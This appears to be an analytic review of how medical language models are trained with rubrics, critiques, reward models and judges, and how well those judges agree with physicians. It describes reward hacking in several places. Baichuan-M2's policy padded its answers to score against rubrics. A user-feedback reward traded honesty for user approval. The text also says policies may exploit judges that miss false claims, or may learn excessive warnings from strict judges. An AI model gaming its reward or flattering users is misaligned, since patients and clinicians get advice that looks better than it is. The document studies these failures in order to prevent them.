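Hsu and colleagues trained RGPO on medical questions and tested it on medical questions. People often call a success of this kind transfer to medicine, but the phrase can mean three different things:

- Method transfer means that a training method still works when developers rerun it with medical data and medical feedback.
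- Judge transfer means that a judge or critic built on general data gives sound verdicts on medical answers.
- Skill transfer means that a model trained on feedback in one domain improves in another, where it received no feedback.

One kind of transfer can occur without the others. If a general-purpose judge rewards a fluent answer with a wrong dose, training may run smoothly and still make the model more dangerous. RGPO is evidence of method transfer. Song and colleagues' writing experiment is evidence about skill transfer, since most of the gain on stories disappeared on other kinds of writing.

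Answers to medical questions are hard to grade. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quark Medical Alignment* that the right answer often depends on the patient's history and test results, and that guidelines differ between regions and institutions. Few medical questions outside examinations have answers a program can check, and only people with medical training can grade the rest.

### A critique that withholds the answer

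*Gaokerena* (Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues, 2026) used critiques to train a Persian medical model called Gaokerena-R. The student was Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The training questions were multiple-choice, taken from Indian medical entrance exams and translated from English by another model.

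When the student answered a question wrongly, the pipeline could build a preference pair in two ways. In one, the teacher received the correct answer and wrote the reasoning that leads to it. In the other, the teacher wrote a critique that identified the conceptual error without revealing the answer, and the student tried again. If the second attempt was correct, it became the preferred answer and the first attempt became the rejected one. The pipeline then used DPO to train the student on about 11,000 pairs.

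The critique route supplied only about one pair in 20, or roughly 550 pairs, and teacher solutions supplied the rest. If the student had retried every question it got wrong, only about 5% of retries would have succeeded, whereas guessing among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time. Either the student usually stuck to its first answer, or the pipeline used the critique route on only some of the questions. A correct retry can also contain poor reasoning, because the student may have guessed the answer.

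The results depend heavily on how the model answers. The table shows percent accuracy on a Persian translation of the medical questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and on a 168-question Iranian medical exam. Gaokerena-V is a sister model trained on Persian medical articles and physicians' answers, but not on preference pairs.

| Model and way of answering | Medical MMLU | Iranian examination |
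|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B, direct answer | 46.64 | 34.52 |
| Gaokerena-V, direct answer | 49.31 | 38.69 |
| Gaokerena-R, direct answer | 46.28 | 35.11 |
| Gaokerena-R, five reasoned answers and a vote | 52.98 | 46.42 |

Ghassabi and colleagues report that Gaokerena-R scored 6.34 points higher on MMLU than its base model, Aya-Expanse. But Aya-Expanse answered each question once, without reasoning, while Gaokerena-R reasoned through each question five times and took a majority vote, with Aya-Expanse breaking ties. When both models answered directly, Gaokerena-R did slightly worse on MMLU. Voting alone can raise accuracy, especially for a model whose answers vary as much as Aya-Expanse's. In five runs with reasoning, Aya-Expanse chose the same option every time on only 44 of the 168 examination questions.

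A fairer comparison sampled five answers from each model and estimated the chance of getting at least one correct answer in one, two or three attempts. Gaokerena-R beat both other models in all three cases, so the preference training probably improved its reasoning, though by how much is uncertain.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the critique. Because 95% of the pairs come from the teacher's own solutions, most of any improvement could come from imitating a stronger model. A direct test would train three copies of Aya-Expanse on the same number of pairs. The preferred answers would be retries after a critique for the first copy, retries after the bare word "incorrect" for the second, and the teacher's solutions for the third.

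Ghassabi and colleagues argue that retries make training converge more stably because the student model wrote them and already assigns them fairly high probability. Chen and colleagues' study of code supports the idea that such answers are easier to learn. But a retry that changes one step of the first attempt closely resembles it, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of similar answers can lower the probability of both. The published DPO loss curve can't settle this because it covers a mixture of both kinds of pairs.

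Gaokerena-R's written answers were also no more accurate than Gaokerena-V's, despite its better examination results. Both models answered the same 1,600 open-ended medical questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked each factual claim. It labeled 18.03% of Gaokerena-R's claims false, compared with 17.73% of Gaokerena-V's.

### From a checklist to a reward

Most of the larger medical projects train on rubrics. Suppose a doctor asks whether to raise the insulin dose of a pregnant patient whose fasting glucose is too high. A rubric might give 8 points for noting that the reading is above the guideline's limit, 6 for warning about low blood sugar and 3 for suggesting dietary advice, and subtract 8 for recommending a large increase without monitoring. An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores 11 of 17 points, and the policy receives only the resulting 0.65, not the text of the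 criteria.

*Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model largely with rubrics. Clinicians chose criteria for a set of example cases and weighted them from −10 to 10. A language model then learned to write a rubric for any new case, and another model graded answers against it. The grader often misread negative criteria. When asked whether an answer matched a description of bad behaviour, it tended to judge whether the answer was good. The team fixed this by writing separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

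Training had three reinforcement learning stages. The first used questions with definite answers, the second used rubrics for open questions, and the third used conversations with a simulated patient. Small models played the patient inconsistently and revealed details that the doctor hadn't asked about, which made training unstable and hindered convergence. The team split the simulator into separate parts for playing the patient, checking facts and ending the conversation, and trained on short stretches of dialogue to keep errors from building up.

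*Baichuan-M2* also describes four changes to GRPO:

- The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation.
- The loss is divided by a fixed maximum length instead of by each answer's own length.
- The limit on increases in a token's probability is looser than the limit on decreases, which helps preserve variety.
- The KL penalty is gone.

The first two changes also define Dr. GRPO. They suit rubrics, whose graded scores often differ by only a few hundredths between similar answers. The team's own reason is that dividing by the standard deviation distorts the balance between tasks of different difficulty.

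Removing the KL penalty is harder to justify in medical training than in mathematics, because a language model that grades open-ended medical answers may become less accurate as the policy drifts. The team said it removed the penalty to let the reward grow freely and to save computation.

The policy did learn to exploit the rubrics in one familiar way, by writing long, repetitive answers that tried to cover everything, since almost every criterion rewards mentioning something. The team added a bonus of 4/√length to the rubric score, which is 0.1 for an answer of 1,600 tokens and 0.2 for one of 400. The bonus applies only when a group's rubric scores are already above a threshold, and only to the better answers in the group. This avoids the problem that *EFRame* describes, in which a brevity bonus determines the ranking of answers that are all wrong. On a sample of HealthBench questions, answers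 became shorter while scores continued to rise.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, grades models' answers on 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. On its hardest 1,000 conversations, Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 and GPT-5 scored 46.2. According to the team, no other model had passed 32 at the time. This is strong evidence that the method transfers, since reinforcement learning with an imperfect judge produced a competitive medical model. But we can't tell from the score which of the many changes mattered. HealthBench also grades with checklists, much like the training reward, so a habit of covering many points could raise both without improving the advice as much.

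### Safety as a veto

Adding up the scores for each criterion lets a good explanation make up for a dangerous recommendation. To prevent this, *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides each rubric into three parts: proficiency (accuracy and completeness), excellence (extras such as empathy), and safety (errors that should disqualify an answer).

In one of their cases, a man asks about a prenatal screening result after an earlier pregnancy ended because of a severe malformation. Two answers interpret the result correctly. The warmer one includes an invented claim of "15+ years" of experience reviewing such reports. It fails the safety criterion, although readers might well prefer its confident tone.

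Geng and colleagues trained a reward model to compare two answers on one criterion at a time. They used the Bradley-Terry loss with the criterion as an additional input.

For GRPO, they combine the results into a single reward,

r = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + β) − λS₃, with λ ≥ 1 + β,

where S₁ is the proficiency score, S₂ the number of excellence criteria met and S₃ the number of safety violations. The first term can't exceed 1 + β, so one violation outweighs everything else an answer does well. Geng and colleagues describe this as keeping the criteria separate, but the policy still receives one number, and the separation lies in how they calculate it.

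They also claim that the veto stops training from moving towards unsafe answers. GRPO's comparison within groups weakens this claim. Take four answers whose first term is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and suppose that β is 0.2:

| Unsafe answers | Penalty per violation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Only the first | 1.2 | −1.70, 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 |
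| All four | 1.2 | 1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 |

With a small penalty, training reinforces the unsafe answer because it is otherwise the best. With the veto, training discourages that answer instead. But when all four answers each contain one violation, subtracting the group's mean cancels the penalty, and training reinforces the original unsafe answer as strongly as if the rubric had no safety criterion. The veto therefore works only if the policy sometimes produces a safer answer to the same question. Giving no positive advantage to any answer with a violation would fix this.

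Geng and colleagues compared their method with two other algorithms and with a reward that is a weighted sum of all criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B with each and tested the resulting models on their own benchmark of 795 questions.

| Training | Overall | Safety | Proficiency | Excellence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.05 | 85.10 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
| PPO | 74.20 | 87.40 | 88.10 | 89.50 |
| GRPO, blended reward | 73.15 | 81.50 | 91.20 | 89.10 |
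| GRPO, safety veto | 76.39 | 90.26 | 90.85 | 92.80 |

On these figures, the blended reward raised proficiency slightly but lowered safety by almost 9 points. Geng and colleagues explain that a policy can make up for safety penalties by writing longer and more fluent answers. That is plausible, but the bottom row looks unreliable. The paper gives the same three values, 90.85, 92.80 and 90.26, for the reward model's accuracy in a different experiment. The reward model's accuracy and the quality of a policy's answers are very unlikely to match to two decimal places three times by chance, so at least one of the two rows is probably wrong.

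The comparison of algorithms also supports weaker conclusions about stability than Geng and colleagues draw. They attribute PPO's lower score to unstable training and noisy gradients, but report no gradient measurements or repeated seeds. DPO trained on stored answers from three larger models, whereas GRPO trained on the policy's own answers, so the source of the data could explain DPO's result just as well as the loss could.

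Geng and colleagues also tested Rubrics as Rewards, an earlier method that Gunjal and colleagues introduced in 2025. They relabeled an existing medical preference data set using several kinds of rubric and trained Qwen3-8B on each version. When the model saw no criteria, it scored 79.03 with the Rubrics as Rewards labels and 80.53 with the original labels. When it judged one criterion at a time, it scored 81.32 with Rubrics as Rewards and 83.60 with ProMedical's rubrics. This comparison comes from the developers of ProMedical, whose rubrics are about five times as long. The gain from judging criteria separately is a more trustworthy finding because it appeared with every kind of rubric.

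### When several rewards compete

A medical assistant that people use has to meet more than one standard. Xu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Quark assistant, combined rewards for factual correctness, helpfulness, rubric scores, user reactions and formatting. Their account is useful because it describes failures as well as the final design.

The first difficulty is that rewards have different scales. Suppose a formatting check returns 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a reward model returns scores with a standard deviation of 5. If the two are independent and a developer adds them, the reward model accounts for 99% of the variance in the sum, and the formatting check hardly affects training. Rescaling each reward by its current mean and standard deviation would balance them, but these statistics change rapidly as the policy learns, so the objective keeps shifting. Xu and colleagues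 therefore measure each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and use those values throughout training.

They next tried to make all rewards contribute equally by lowering the weight of any reward whose share of the total grew too large. This made training oscillate. Formatting is easy to learn, so its score rose quickly and its weight fell. The policy's formatting then got worse, the weight rose again, and the cycle repeated. The scheme also put more weight on reasoning before the model could reason well enough to benefit, which mainly amplified noise. Some rarely triggered skills, such as calling an image search, collapsed late in training.

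The replacement multiplies each reward's base weight by three factors. The first raises the weight of a reward that is far below its target. The second lowers the weight of rewards that overlap, so two formatting checks that always agree each count half as much. The third is meant to protect safety by raising a reward's weight when the policy's average confidence on it falls below 0.5. Xu and colleagues report that training was much more stable over 700 steps than when all rewards contributed equally.

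The safety factor is meant to catch rare but fatal errors that averages can hide, but it depends on an average over the whole batch, so it can miss them too. If 3% of answers are dangerous and the rest are clearly safe, the average stays far above 0.5 and the factor remains at 1. ProMedical's veto applies to each answer separately, so it doesn't have this weakness.

This system also uses rankings to address unstable reinforcement learning. One component learns to split an answer into individual claims so that another can check them. When Xu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, the ratio of new to old probability jumped at particular tokens and performance fell. They then averaged the ratio over the whole answer and added a loss based on how the outputs rank, which is equivalent to the Plackett-Luce likelihood. They say the ranking loss makes small differences between similar outputs easier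 to learn. But they made both changes to the same component, so the improvement is only weak evidence that ranking helps.

Training on user reactions created a trade-off between pleasing people and being accurate. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment at Meta in which a model trained to attract likes said farewells such as "Bye!" up to four times as often. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues had a model explain each like or dislike before deciding what it implied about the answer. This raised the accuracy of predicted reactions from 48.5% to 61.0%.

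Even with this precaution, adding the user-feedback reward lowered the honesty score from 0.830 to 0.779, only slightly above the 0.770 of the model before reinforcement learning. Average answer length fell from 573 to 412. In a live test, the completion rate, which the team treats as a sign that users stay, rose from 64.0% with the existing system to 70.2% with the new one. People evidently liked the new answers, but that doesn't show the answers were more truthful.

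### Agreement between judges and physicians

Geng and colleagues directly tested whether a general model can judge medical answers as physicians do. Each judge compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, and the choices of licensed physicians with at least five years of practice counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the physicians. Guessing would reach 50%.

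| Judge | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2 | 92.1 | 65.7 |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a general reward model | 79.4 | 81.7 | 60.4 |
| Medical-o1-verifier, a medical reward model | 77.2 | 73.3 | 53.0 |
| Meditron-70B, a medical language model | 64.9 | 60.2 | 57.2 |
| ProMedical's reward model | 90.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 |

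Large general models applied written medical criteria well when judging whether an answer was accurate and complete, but did much worse when judging safety, where mistakes are most harmful. The two medical models from other developers did worse than the large general models on every part, so medical training alone doesn't guarantee a good judge of medical answers. However, Meditron-70B had never been trained to judge answers. The general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

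ProMedical's own reward model agreed with the physicians most often on safety, but the comparison favors it because its training rubrics came from the same process as the benchmark's. The safety result is also based on only 230 pairs. GPT-5's 77.4% agreement has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance, but the reward model's 10-point lead over GPT-5 probably isn't.

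Physicians agreed closely with one another on this benchmark, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two people choose neighbouring grades. While preparing the training data, Geng and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched those of experts 93.2% of the time, but this percentage isn't comparable with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If half of all verdicts are positive, chance agreement is 50% and 93.2% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.86, but if 90% are positive, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.62.

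About 23% of GPT-4.1's mistakes came from overly permissive criteria on medical risk, and 17% from misunderstood medical terms. Geng and colleagues describe the judge as too lenient on safety, but they define its most common type of error as flagging a violation in an answer that had none, which would make it too strict. During training, a policy can exploit a judge that overlooks dangerous advice, while a policy trained against an overly strict judge may learn to refuse or to fill its answers with warnings.

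General models can also write poor criteria. In one case, a user asked a model to reply as a doctor to a question about a relative with liver cancer. Gemini 3 Pro's draft rubric disqualified an otherwise good answer for disclosing that it came from an AI. A physician reversed the criterion, so that disclosure became a sign of safe behaviour. Baichuan-M2's rubric writer matched clinicians' rubrics in 92.7% of comparisons over 100 cases, but GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as matching when they addressed the same general aspect of an answer. The figure therefore measures how well the generated rubrics cover the right topics and doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts are right.

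Physicians agree less when they have no explicit criterion. In Xu and colleagues' annotations, experts saw no significant difference in correctness between the answers in up to half of all pairs. Standard training discards such ties, which leaves the reward model with the easy comparisons. Adding 500 ties raised accuracy on multi-turn conversations from 76.7% to 79.6%, but adding 1,000 lowered it to 74.6%. The loss for ties is meant to bring the two scores together, but the published formula, −log σ(|r₁ − r₂|), falls as they move apart, so it can't be the one that helped, at least as written.

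Rubric scores from the same project agreed with human annotators on some kinds of fault and not on others. Xu and colleagues report the ratio of correctly to incorrectly ranked pairs, which converts to these percentages:

| Fault in the worse answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Seriously misunderstands the question | 83% |
| Leaves out a core topic | 77% |
| Contains a medical risk | 56% |
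| Contradicts itself | 33% |
| Repeats paragraphs | 29% |

Rubrics work well for detecting omissions because each criterion checks whether an answer contains something. They are close to useless for detecting medical risk, and they favour the worse answer when the flaw is contradiction or repetition. A policy trained on such scores would learn to add material even when it contradicts earlier parts of the answer.

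Checking individual claims against medical sources doesn't fully close this gap. Xu and colleagues' fact-checking judge, a 4-billion-parameter model with access to retrieved documents, recognized 92% of correct claims but only 35% of incorrect ones. The judge therefore rarely penalizes the policy for correct claims, but it misses about two in three false ones, and the policy can learn which ones it misses.

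### Training in one domain and testing in another

Some medical results may reflect skill transfer between domains, but the models also trained on medical data, so the two effects are hard to separate. In Baichuan-M2's first reinforcement learning stage, the model practised mathematics, programming, general instructions and medical questions together. It then improved clearly on complex diagnosis and treatment planning, and less on factual medical questions. Its score on competition mathematics stayed about the same. The team expected this pattern because it had aimed to improve reasoning. But practice on diagnosis would improve diagnosis even if nothing carried over from mathematics.

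Geng and colleagues tested transfer between languages. They trained a policy with GRPO, using their reward model, which had learned mostly from English criteria, and then tested the policy on Chinese medical tasks. On every task, the policy beat a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The largest gain was 28.9%, on psychiatric questions. This suggests that a reward model's medical standards can carry over to another language. However, any reasonable reward might have improved on supervised training, and the experiment did not test transfer outside medicine.

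Policies trained with the same reward model also did better on HealthBench than policies trained with Rubrics as Rewards or with ordinary medical preferences. This shows that they didn't merely learn the quirks of ProMedical's own test. But both benchmarks are medical, so the result doesn't show whether feedback on essays or code makes a model a better medical adviser.

A clean experiment on skill transfer would exclude medical material from the preference training. Three copies of one model would train on the same general questions with feedback from the same judge, one receiving critiques, one rankings and one scores. A fourth copy would receive no feedback. Physicians would then compare the copies' answers to medical questions without knowing which copy wrote them. Running each version with several seeds would show whether differences between the forms of feedback exceed the ordinary variation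 between runs. Repeating the experiment with medical questions for training and general questions for testing would show whether transfer works in both directions.

Testing whether a judge transfers to a new domain requires more than measuring its agreement on stored answers, because Ye and Benton found that judges with similar agreement at the start can differ greatly after several hundred steps of training. The test would have to use a general judge to train a medical policy, with physicians grading checkpoints along the way to detect over-optimization. The physicians who built ProMedical's benchmark needed about 30 minutes to assess one pair of answers, so comparing 300 pairs at each of five checkpoints would take 750 hours.
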